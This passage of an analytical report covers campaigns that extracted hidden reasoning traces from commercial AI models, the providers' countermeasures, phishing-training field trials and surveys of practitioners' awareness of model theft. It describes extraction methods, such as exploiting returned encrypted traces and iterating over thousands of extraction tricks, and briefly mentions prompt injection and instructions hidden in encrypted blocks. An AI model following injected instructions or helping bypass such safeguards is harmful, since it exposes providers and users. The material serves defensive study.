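Many of these campaigns tried to obtain Claude's hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic, Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning as part of the visible answer, while Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered the original hidden traces.

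They could attempt this because the provider gives the customer a copy of the trace, encrypted so that the customer can't read it. A model often needs its earlier reasoning when the customer sends the next message. To avoid storing the trace, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send the encrypted copy to the customer's program, which returns it with the next request.

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, recovered traces from all three providers with only an ordinary customer's access. They exploited the way the services handled the encrypted text, without breaking the encryption. They didn't have the originals, so they couldn't check the recovered traces word for word. Instead, on 120 programming problems, they compared the length of each recovered trace with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported. The two usually agreed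 closely, which suggests the recovered traces were complete but doesn't prove every word was right.

Panfilov and colleagues then looked at logs that developers had posted in public repositories. They recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials from 315,320 encrypted blocks. Items from genuine user sessions included 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. The overall total is fewer than one item for every 500 blocks, but a single working key can be enough to break into an account.

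Some of the personal data had never appeared in the user's input, because the model had drawn it from its stored memory of the user. Some users had removed sensitive details from the readable part of a log before posting it, but couldn't see the ones left in the encrypted part. That part was encrypted to keep the provider's secrets from its customers.

Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in early July and reported the weakness to the providers. After the providers acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. This is better evidence than a company's own assurance because the researchers tried the attacks again themselves, but it covers only the attacks they already knew.

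A real campaign targeted OpenAI in the same month. OpenAI says the activity began in the first week of July and that the operators manipulated its models without breaking the encryption or entering a database. The campaign peaked on 24 and 25 July, when over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, or about four each. OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users who had sent similar prompts, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. OpenAI says it had completely stopped the campaign by 28 July.

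OpenAI describes the requests as "not necessarily successful" and gives no success rate, so the operators could have obtained a lot of reasoning or none. The company says that people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign, but it isn't sure that all the operators belonged to one group. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

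OpenAI closed the route that let someone recover another user's reasoning, and it now holds back output that seems to contain a hidden reasoning trace. Tom's Hardware reports that, as of September, OpenAI still had to extend these protections to copies of its models that partner companies host. Until then, an attacker could look for the least protected copy.

### How much the new protections reduced extraction

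On 12 October, Anthropic announced that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic considers its new safeguards about as robust as those that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that on some days the amount of extracted reasoning was too small to measure.

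Anthropic limited which accounts and models could use an encrypted trace, and stopped new accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation. It also used a two-stage classifier to block requests intended to extract reasoning, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. It imposed tighter usage limits on persistent offenders and banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours.

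In November, OpenAI reported results from internal red-teaming, in which a company's testers attack its own system. With new protections, the testers' success rate fell from 54.0% to 0.2% for earlier reasoning and from 22.9% to 0.9% for current reasoning. If the rates for current reasoning had applied to the 16,000 requests at July's peak, the attackers would have obtained about 3,660 traces without the new protections and 144 with them.

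Both companies measured their own defences, and no outsider has confirmed the results. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* stresses that Anthropic's figures do not come from an independent audit and cover only the company's own platform. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so its count would stay low if attackers kept collecting traces by a method it hadn't noticed.

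The reductions are also a poor measure of the value of output restriction itself, and a provider that only hid its traces couldn't expect the same result. Both companies were already withholding full traces when the campaigns began, so the figures measure how well they now enforce that restriction. In Anthropic's case, the figures also reflect bans, usage limits and a classifier. CNN Chile links the fall to the classifier's introduction, but Anthropic hasn't published a figure for each measure.

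Even a hundredfold reduction may leave an attacker with plenty of data. If Alibaba had obtained one trace from each of its 151 million exchanges, a hundredth of that would still be 1.5 million traces. Zhang and colleagues used only 10,000 replies in their main tests. Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns harvested. Neither company has reported whether a model trained on what attackers can still obtain is any worse. In the laboratory, student models sometimes did nearly as well without real traces.

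A low average success rate can also be misleading if the attacker adapts. Anthropic describes one developer that tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the developer then used the successful tricks in a larger campaign. If 0.2% of 12,000 tricks worked, the attacker would have 24 to repeat. Protection then depends on how quickly the provider notices the repetition, which the success rate doesn't measure.

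Attackers can also move to another model. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable 5 while developing its GLM-5.3 model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged less protected. This is some of the best evidence that protection affects attackers' choices, although it comes only from Anthropic.

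It is also evidence that protecting one model may not prevent copying. CAISSI, a US government testing centre, later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at cybersecurity tasks. How much of that ability came from extraction is unknown.

Anthropic admits that it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round its defences, according to CNN Chile. It expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely. The French technology site Clubic reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long the protections will work against new methods.

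### Conversations bought from other people

Classifiers, bans and usage limits act on requests to the provider's own service, so they can't stop a company from buying records of other people's conversations with the model. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime trained on transcripts from data vendors, who had bought them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations with Claude.

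MiniMax allegedly ran a proxy service through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect training data. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, since a company could also run such a service to make money.

When a company buys logs, the provider sees only the original users, who have done nothing unusual. Anthropic can reduce the supply by closing proxy services' accounts, but it can't take back transcripts that someone has already saved.

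Withholding the reasoning trace still has some effect here, because a log contains only what the service returned. Anthropic says that summarising Claude's reasoning makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. But buyers can expand answers and summaries into new traces, as Zhang and colleagues did. A buyer might also have recovered the real traces from any encrypted blocks in the logs before the providers fixed the weakness that Panfilov and colleagues found.

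### The denials, and the dispute over training data

Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's later account of the July campaign doesn't contradict this, because the campaign was small until 24 July, eight days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Anthropic's allegations are harder to reconcile with the denial, since it had accused Moonshot of extraction in February, five months before the release.

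Panfilov and colleagues also compared the Claude traces they had recovered with traces from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that their research suggested Moonshot might have found a way to take reasoning from American models, and that it also implicated GLM-5.2. But a resemblance can't show how a company obtained its training data, because a model could pick up Claude's style from purchased logs or from text other people published.

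China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the wider US accusations on 9 September. It argued that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a common, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate, and distils its own models. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the Chinese companies did what Anthropic alleges, and whether doing so was unlawful.

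Critics also accuse the American companies of inconsistency. AI developers have trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing and pictures, often without asking, and now object when competitors train on their models' output. The Decoder wrote "yes, you read that right" when it introduced Google's and OpenAI's complaints about data theft.

Anthropic's case rests partly on ownership of the output, but the company also objects to false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, and argues that a copy can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Using a stolen card is wrong whatever the victim trained its models on, so the charge of inconsistency doesn't rebut that complaint. The charge is stronger against Google's description of the copying itself as theft of intellectual property. Neither argument helps settle whether the accused companies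 ran the campaigns.

### Costs to honest customers

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged customers for some requests that its filters block, even if Claude produces no answer. It wants to make repeated extraction attempts expensive, and says it charges only where the filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. But a customer who sends a million legitimate requests could have almost 1,000 blocked, and might have to pay for them.

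Longer tasks are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If false alarms occurred at random at the maximum rate of 0.1%, a program that sent 200 requests to complete a task would have an 18% chance of at least one blocked request. In practice, false alarms probably fall mostly on people whose work resembles extraction, such as researchers who study how models reason. They could face a much higher rate, while most other customers would never notice the filter.

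The restrictions on editing earlier parts of a conversation have also disrupted some customers' software. Anthropic says developers may need to adjust programs that shorten a long conversation, insert reminders or change the available tools midway through, and it has published instructions for making these adjustments. Anthropic says it has itself turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers.

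US security agencies advise providers to make targeted changes to a model's responses when they suspect malicious distillation, according to eSecurity Planet. This resembles adaptive misinformation, which gives false answers to suspicious queries. The agencies' measure, too, could harm honest customers, who would notice a blocked request but might rely on an altered answer.

Researchers have also lost a source of data. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google probably hid Gemini's reasoning traces because it feared distillation, and notes that prominent early research on reasoning had used those traces.

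Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for customers to audit AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks. If an agent deletes the wrong file, its full trace might show whether it misread its instructions or obeyed a malicious web page, but a summary may leave that step out. Panfilov and colleagues also warn that an attacker could hide malicious instructions inside an encrypted block, where a developer reviewing the log can't see them.

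Providers offer summaries as a compromise. More detailed summaries would make agents easier to audit, but they could also help attackers, as summaries did in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

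## Field trials of security awareness training

The operators of the campaigns in the previous section mostly opened accounts and sent queries, which required no help from the providers' employees. Security awareness training addresses thefts that need an employee to do something, such as hand over a password or open a malicious file. Most large trials of this training study phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to reveal a password or run harmful software.

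### From a lesson to a prevented theft

Companies train staff in several ways. In an annual course, staff usually watch videos and answer a quiz. In simulated phishing, the company sends staff fake attacks and shows a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Researchers call this embedded training because the lesson arrives during ordinary work. Some companies also send reminders to stay alert. Others add a button to the email program that forwards suspicious messages to the security team, and teach staff to use it.

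Suppose an engineer with access to a model's weights receives an email that seems to come from the IT department and asks her to log in again. For training to prevent a theft, several things have to happen:

1. She notices something odd, such as an unfamiliar web address.
2. She judges that the email is probably an attack and not just a clumsy message from IT.
3. She refrains from entering her password.
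4. She reports the email to the security team.
5. The team responds in time, by blocking the fake page and resetting any passwords that colleagues have already entered there.

The first three steps protect her own account, and the last two protect colleagues who received the same email. A quiz tests only whether people can notice and judge such an email. Workplace trials usually count clicks, and some also count reports.

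### Clicks with and without training

Some fake emails fool far more people than others, so a company can't tell whether training works just by watching its click rate over time. It needs to compare trained people with an untrained group that receives the same emails, as three large trials did.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analysed a trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a US healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly divided them into five groups and sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Anyone who clicked saw a lesson if they were in one of the first four groups, or only an error page if they were in the fifth. The lessons were either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email the employee had clicked.

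Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a logistics, finance and transport company that sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page if they did something dangerous after clicking, such as entering a password.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested advance training in a trial of 12,511 employees at a US financial technology firm. About half took a course with videos and a quiz, and nearly all the rest took the same course with added exercises. The other 462 received no training until the trial was over. Once the first two groups had been trained, every employee received one simulated phishing email.

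| Trial | Clicks per 1,000 emails, untrained | Clicks per 1,000 emails, trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 137.6 | 120.4 | 17 fewer (12.5%) |
| Lain and colleagues, 15 months | 52.4 | 61.0 | 9 more (16%) |
| Rozema and Davis | 98 | 105 | 7 more (7%) |

The first row weights the ten emails used at UC San Diego Health equally, and the second is calculated on the assumption that the company's two halves were the same size.

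Only Ho and colleagues found a benefit. After adjusting for the choice of email and other differences, they estimated that lessons reduced the odds of a click by 9.5%, with an uncertainty range of 5% to about 14%. The effect is probably real, but it amounts to one prevented click for every 58 emails.

The difference between the trained and untrained click rates would matter little to an attacker who needs only one victim. Suppose 20 engineers can reach a model's weights, the attacker emails all of them, and each decides independently whether to click. The chance that at least one clicks is 95% at the untrained rate and 92% at the trained rate. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. At UC San Diego Health, 9.7% of employees clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth month.

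The wording of the email mattered much more than the training. A message about a suspended Outlook account fooled 1.8% of recipients, and one about a new vacation policy fooled 30.8%.

The 15-month trial had the least favourable results for the training industry. Employees who were eligible for the training page clicked more, and entered passwords or enabled malicious macros 27% more often. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of respondents who remembered the page said it made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have mistaken the page for a security system that had just stopped a real attack. This is a plausible explanation for the results, but only 151 people completed the questionnaire.

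Rozema and Davis's title claims more than their data support. Because only 462 employees were untrained, the difference of 7 clicks per 1,000 has a margin of error of about 28 per 1,000. Their trial is therefore compatible with a modest harm, no effect, or a benefit as large as the one Ho and colleagues found.

These trials also disagree on when training helps. At UC San Diego Health, lessons cut clicks on an email about a compromised login from 34 to 11 per 1,000, but made almost no difference to the vacation email. Rozema and Davis saw signs of the reverse, with training reducing clicks on the hardest emails and increasing them on the easiest. They describe this pattern as not statistically significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. A company therefore has little basis for expecting training to work better on either easy or hard emails.

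Ho and colleagues also examined the annual course that every employee had to take. People who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as people who had last taken it more than a year earlier and were overdue to repeat it. This is weaker evidence than the trial of lessons because there was no group that had never taken the course, so the comparison would miss an effect that never faded. But earlier studies suggest that such effects do fade within months, so if the course was useful, people who had taken it recently should have clicked less often.

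A simple warning reduced clicks far more than any lesson did. In the 15-month trial, the company displayed a notice above some of the fake emails saying that the message looked suspicious. Employees clicked on 101 of every 1,000 emails without the notice and 36 of every 1,000 with it. A longer notice that listed the reasons was not statistically significantly better. The trial may overstate the benefit of notices, because the company put them only on fake emails and some employees may have learned that a notice meant a test. In normal use, notices would also appear on harmless messages, and people might start to ignore them.

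### Why the lessons do so little

Most people don't read security awareness training material. At UC San Diego Health, over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%.

Employees who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who received such lessons but never completed one. Ho and colleagues think the lesson may have contributed to this difference, because completing a static page brought no such benefit. However, employees had to answer every question to complete an interactive lesson, and those willing to do so may already have been more careful. Each additional static lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking, but this doesn't prove that the lessons caused harm, since only people who keep clicking get the chance to complete several.

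Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of being caught. They worked with a Swiss company that sent three simulated phishing emails to each of 4,554 employees over six weeks. Among employees who entered a password, one group saw a lesson at once, a second received a notice the next morning with a link to the lesson, and a third received only a warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. The control group received no message. The table covers people who entered a password at least once.

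| What followed the first failure | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three | Repeat failures per 1,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% | 33 |
| Lesson at once | 21.2% | 0.7% | 23 |
| Notice and lesson the next morning | 13.7% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Warning without a lesson | 14.0% | 1.5% | 14 |

The last column shows repeat failures, meaning every failure after a person's first, divided by all the emails sent to that group. The immediate lesson prevented about 10 repeat failures per 1,000 emails and the warning about 18. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the lesson's content added anything. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from being reminded that phishing exists.

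Lain and colleagues have better evidence that the training content adds little than they have about reminders. The warning also went to the employee's manager, so fear of consequences may explain part of the effect. The researchers acknowledge that they never tested a reminder by itself.

The researchers also interviewed 25 volunteers, 20 of whom had fallen for at least two of the emails. Almost none of those who had seen the training page had gone through it, often because they were busy or had already understood that they had failed a test. The few who read it said they already knew the advice. They had clicked because they were rushing through a full inbox, and another explanation of suspicious web addresses would not have changed that.

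In this trial, the company promised some employees a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email, but they reported no more than anyone else. Compulsory training for people who had failed twice also made no detectable difference, but only about 21 people in the group had failed twice, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

If the benefit comes from reminders, it should fade as the gap between emails grows. The six-week trial left at least two weeks between emails and found a clear reduction in repeat failures. UC San Diego Health sent one email a month and saw a small benefit. The 15-month trial averaged one email every eight weeks and found no benefit. These results fit that pattern, but the trials also used different emails, lessons and workforces.

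A lesson after a click may even make people more likely to click again. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, such as how much email their job involves. After adjusting for these differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click and the lesson after it raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

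This was not a randomised trial, and everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so it is impossible to tell from the records what effect clicking without a lesson would have had. Hydari and colleagues found that the increase largely disappeared when the lesson appealed to emotion or explained how to report an email. But each lesson accompanied only one fake email, so differences between the emails could explain some of this result.

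### Why reviews of the research look more favourable

Training looks more effective in reviews that combine many studies. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) pooled 69 studies in a meta-analysis. They measured the effect of training as d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores).

| Outcome | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
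|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| Knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behaviour | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 |
| Behaviour | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.02 means the average trained person does better than about 85% of untrained people, and a d of 0.36 means they do better than about 64%.

Prümmer and colleagues' conclusion that current training is clearly unable to change behaviour is too strong, because their interval for behaviour includes both zero and a large benefit. It also includes the result from UC San Diego Health, where a standard conversion turns the 9.5% reduction in odds into a d of about 0.055, which is tiny but well inside the interval. The meta-analysis and the large trials therefore contradict each other less than the headline figure of 0.75 suggests.

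Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Schöni, Roch and colleagues (2025), for example, found that people were better at detecting phishing emails after training and had better attitudes to security. But people sorting emails for a study know that some are fake, and have no other work to finish. Prümmer told Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, that the field has become "extremely good at changing these precursors to behaviour" but not the behaviour itself. This fits Lain and colleagues' interviews, in which the people who fell for the emails could often recite the rules.

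According to Ho and colleagues' survey of earlier work, people do better on security quizzes straight after training but return to their old scores within four or five months. One study found that the improvement had gone after a month. Tests given on the day of training therefore show a benefit that a company with an annual course would rarely see.

Many studies also lack an untrained group. *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* covered 142 papers and found that most reported positive effects. However, most were not experiments, and many had small samples or tested people who were not employees. The most common design compared people before and after training. If a company used this design and sent the vacation email before training and the one about a suspended Outlook account afterwards, clicks could fall by 94% because the email changed, even if nobody had learned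 anything.

Publication bias may inflate the average further, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. In an experiment with 20 people in each group, d has to reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant. If only significant results from such experiments were published, the published average would be at least 0.64 even if training did almost nothing. Trials of roughly this size are common in the older literature. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists trials with 36, 40 and 63 participants that each found a benefit from some form of training. It is unclear how much publication bias has affected the meta-analysis.

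Early results can also shrink as data accumulate. In a conference poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis (2025) announced that interactive training had raised reporting by 37% among about 4,000 employees. The later paper covered three times as many employees, apparently from the same firm. In it, reporting was only 11% higher after interactive training than without training (9.9% against 8.9%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

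### Staff reports as an early warning

The evidence for reporting buttons is more encouraging. In the 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues gave about 21,000 employees a reporting button, and reports came in at a steady rate until the end. About 10% of the reports of fake emails came within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

Lain and colleagues apply these figures to a phishing email that reaches 100 people in a company. They expect 8 to 25 reports and consider it very likely that at least one will arrive within five minutes. The five-minute estimate is a little optimistic if there are only 8 reports. If each report has a 10% chance of arriving that quickly, the chance of at least one is 57% with 8 reports and 93% with 25. In either case, at least one report is very likely within half an hour.

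Employees' reports were accurate enough to be useful. Of the emails they reported, 68% were malicious or tests, and counting spam as correct raises this to 79%. An automated system checked every report first, leaving the IT department only about 1.5 cases a day to decide. In the last five months, employees made 918 reports of real phishing emails that had got past the company's filter. The company searched for similar messages and linked these reports to 252 large campaigns totalling 28,830 emails. Lain and colleagues believe the reports would have revealed these campaigns soon after they began, but did not measure how many thefts a quick response prevented.

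An early report helps only if somebody acts on it before a colleague clicks. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 fake emails that drew both clicks and reports, and found that the first report came before the first click for nine of them. The typical lead for those nine was about half an hour, so the researchers suggest that companies would need an automated response to act in time.

Training may do little to make employees report more emails or report them sooner. Trained employees in Rozema and Davis's study reported 97 of every 1,000 emails and untrained ones 89, a difference that could be due to chance, and training did not reliably make the first report come sooner. Lain and colleagues found that people who were thanked and told their report was correct went on to report more. But everyone in that group had already reported a malicious email, while the comparison group included people who had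 only reported harmless ones, so the first group may have been more skilled or more interested. The evidence for an easy reporting button and a security team that reacts quickly is stronger than the evidence for courses on how to use them.

### How far the results carry over to model theft

None of these trials measured whether anyone stole or extracted a model. Their results apply best to stolen credentials, because an email that asks an AI engineer for a password works in the same way as one that asks a nurse. Even then, an attacker who gets a click still has to obtain a working password, get past any second login check, find the weights and copy them out unnoticed. Preventing 17 clicks per 1,000 emails therefore prevents far fewer than 17 thefts, though the actual number is unknown.

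AI engineers may well click less often than the people in these trials. In the 15-month trial, employees who used one specialised program all day, such as shop staff, fell for more emails than office workers did. But someone who wants a model's weights has good reason to study a handful of engineers and write to each of them individually. Lain and colleagues designed their emails to resemble mass campaigns, and the other two organisations used templates from a training company. The results therefore probably understate how often staff would fall for a message that mentions their current project.

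Targeting only a few people also makes an early warning less likely. Office workers in the 15-month trial reported 22% of the fake emails they received. If each recipient has a 22% chance of reporting an email, one sent to three engineers will go unreported 47% of the time, while one sent to 100 people will almost never go unreported.

The trials tested whether people refuse deceptive emails, which is a different skill from deciding who may read a conversation log or noticing that a code repository contains a password. A course might also reduce careless handling of logs and keys, but click rates are not evidence that it does. The results apply even less to an employee who intends to steal the weights, because that person already has access and acts without being deceived.

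Attackers' methods have also changed since most of these trials. Training teaches people to look for signs such as spelling mistakes and clumsy formatting, but a language model can write an email without them. Rozema and Davis leave open whether training can prepare people for such emails. All the trials tested only email, so they can't show how staff would respond to a phone call in a clone of their manager's voice. A caller can pressure someone to answer immediately, and a button in the email program doesn't help during the call.

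Prompt injection is even harder to address through training. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for an AI system to read and follow. If a company's AI agent opens it while working alone, employees may never see the instructions. Teaching developers to limit what an agent can access might reduce the damage, but this is engineering training, and trials that use phishing emails don't measure how well it would work.

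Ho and colleagues think that a company with a limited budget would probably protect its passwords better with technical measures than with training. They suggest password managers, which fill in a password only on the correct site, and hardware login keys. If an engineer who uses a hardware key types her password into a fake login page, the attacker still can't log in with the password alone. Ho and colleagues warn that these measures have practical problems, but the measures still work when the engineer is in a hurry.

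## Surveys and theft cases among people who build and use AI

Phishing trials test whether employees resist deception. A company may also need its engineers to recognise when an interface reveals too much about a model, because an engineer who has never heard of extraction has little reason to question returning confidence scores. Researchers have asked practitioners about their awareness of extraction since 2020, usually as part of research on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them.

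### Whether practitioners recognise extraction

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models.

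The interviewers also showed each organisation a list of 11 attacks and asked which would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data, and six chose model stealing, the second most common answer. The published counts add up to 29, but each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack, so at least one count is wrong. A large retailer said it would be worrying if someone could reverse-engineer its proprietary algorithm. But one security analyst said that spear phishing and malware were the main threats and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

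In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) first asked 139 practitioners an open question about their most pressing security challenges. This avoided showing them a list of threats, which prompts people to worry about things they might not have thought of themselves. Only one practitioner named model stealing. Seven answers mentioned protecting intellectual property, which could include model stealing, and 35 concerned ordinary security problems such as access control.

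Later in the questionnaire, participants read a two-sentence description of model stealing, without its name, and said how relevant it was to them and why. These were the most common reasons:

| Why it was relevant | Answers | Why it was irrelevant | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of intellectual property | 8 | Doesn't apply to our use of the model | 13 |
| Harm to the business | 5 | Outsiders can't query the model | 7 |
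| Profit for a competitor | 5 | Hard to carry out | 4 |
| Financial loss | 4 | Nobody would want to | 3 |
| Credible attacker | 3 | We replace the model too often | 3 |

Most of the reasons participants gave for dismissing model extraction are sensible. A company that offers no interface has nothing to restrict, and if a model changes every week, a copy of it soon loses its value. Others suggest a misunderstanding. One participant thought an outsider would lack the specialist knowledge to interpret the model's behaviour, but an attacker can train a copy on the model's outputs without interpreting them.

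Twenty-four participants said that someone had got round one of their AI systems. Five of their descriptions matched attacks on machine learning: three were evasion, two were poisoning, and none were extraction. This is only weak evidence that extraction is rare, because people may notice the mistakes a poisoned model makes, but copying a model doesn't change how it works.

Participants who said they knew about adversarial machine learning were more worried about the attacks and reported more protective measures. This is weak evidence for training, because Grosse and colleagues didn't test anyone's knowledge, and people who are already worried may go and learn more. The measures they counted were also general, such as documentation and incident response plans. As a check, the questionnaire included an invented attack in which altered training data deletes a model that nobody has trained yet.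 Participants were less concerned about it than about the real attacks, but some still reported high concern.

### What interviews add

Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, which makes it harder for people to overstate what they know. In *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, whom they recruited through the freelancing site Upwork without mentioning security. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning. Only one had put a defence in place, and none monitored a model for attacks.

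Many participants had taken security training. Their companies' courses covered passwords, access to code and data, and phishing, but nobody had learned about attacks on models from these courses. Three had come across the subject at university, and each of them could name at least one threat, but none could describe a specific defence.

Some participants understood the attacks but misjudged their own exposure. One worked for a company that offered its models through an API, and believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems before adversarial examples became a problem. But an ordinary customer can make them by sending queries. Another worked at a bank whose clients could submit inputs and see the model's answers. He thought the security team would stop any attack before it reached the model, but a client can attack by misusing permitted queries, without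 having to get past that team.

Similar misunderstandings also came up while the interviewers were explaining the attacks, and only detailed discussion cleared them up, so a few slides in an annual course would probably not be enough. *Industrial practitioners’ mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021) reports the same confusion between attacks on models and ordinary security threats. According to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), researchers also lack a clear threat model, meaning a shared description of what the attacker knows and can do, so trainers have no agreed account of extraction to draw on.

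Participants also faced obstacles that better knowledge would not have removed. Several had no time in their projects to build defences, some said their clients would refuse any loss of accuracy, and others thought security was somebody else's job. When Mink and colleagues asked how they would protect a model, many said they would look for a ready-made tool in the software libraries or cloud services they already used, but none knew of one. Safer default settings in those products could help engineers who never take a course.

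These interviews are better evidence about why people don't act than about how many don't. Freelancers on Upwork may differ from engineers at a large AI developer, and Mink and colleagues didn't try to estimate how common each problem was.

### Newer surveys

Recent surveys are smaller or less independent. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on models, but the researchers found no such link for a machine learning background.

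With 12 participants, that contrast means very little. The p-values were 0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for work experience in machine learning, just on either side of the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper is also inconsistent about privacy. Its table links concern to work experience in privacy and not to education, while its text reports the reverse.

Kakkad and colleagues also built two capture-the-flag challenges, a more active kind of teaching in which students attack a practice system. They surveyed students at Carnegie Mellon University and concluded that the challenges raised interest in the subject. But the challenges dealt with poisoning rather than model extraction, and interest is even weaker evidence of how people will behave than a quiz score is.

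*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) draws on earlier studies and describes practitioners' awareness of machine learning security as generally low. It attributes this partly to universities, which still teach little about the subject. It also reports that practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft, whereas most research on attacks deals with evasion.

BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) describes a survey by SandboxAQ, which sells security products, of more than 100 senior security leaders in the US and EU. Although 79% of their organisations used AI in production, only 28% had carried out a full security assessment specific to AI. SandboxAQ gains if these numbers alarm people. An organisation without such an assessment may also still restrict its outputs or limit queries.

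### What their interfaces expose

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 what outsiders could do with one of their AI systems. Outsiders could see the outputs of about half the systems (49.1%) and send queries to 39.5%. About 35% of the systems allowed both, which most extraction attacks require. Another 4% allowed both and also gave outsiders the model itself, which makes extraction pointless.

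Participants also said how many queries an outsider could send:

| Queries allowed | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

A limit of 100 queries would stop nearly all the attacks described in earlier sections. It would not stop the copying of a two-class logistic regression that returns its scores, which took Tramèr and colleagues 41 queries on average. About one participant in six set no limit.

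The survey doesn't show how many companies restrict their outputs, because the questionnaire didn't distinguish confidence scores from bare labels. It also can't show whether the participants were right about their own systems. An engineer who builds a model may not know what another team's interface returns, and several of Mink and colleagues' participants said they didn't know what other teams were doing.

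In this sample, knowledge of AI security made no difference to how much access outsiders had, which counts against relying on awareness as a defence. The most likely reason is that a company opens an interface because customers pay for it, whatever its engineers know about extraction. A trained engineer might still choose safer settings within that interface, such as rounded scores, but this survey would not have measured that.

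### Four cases of theft or exposure

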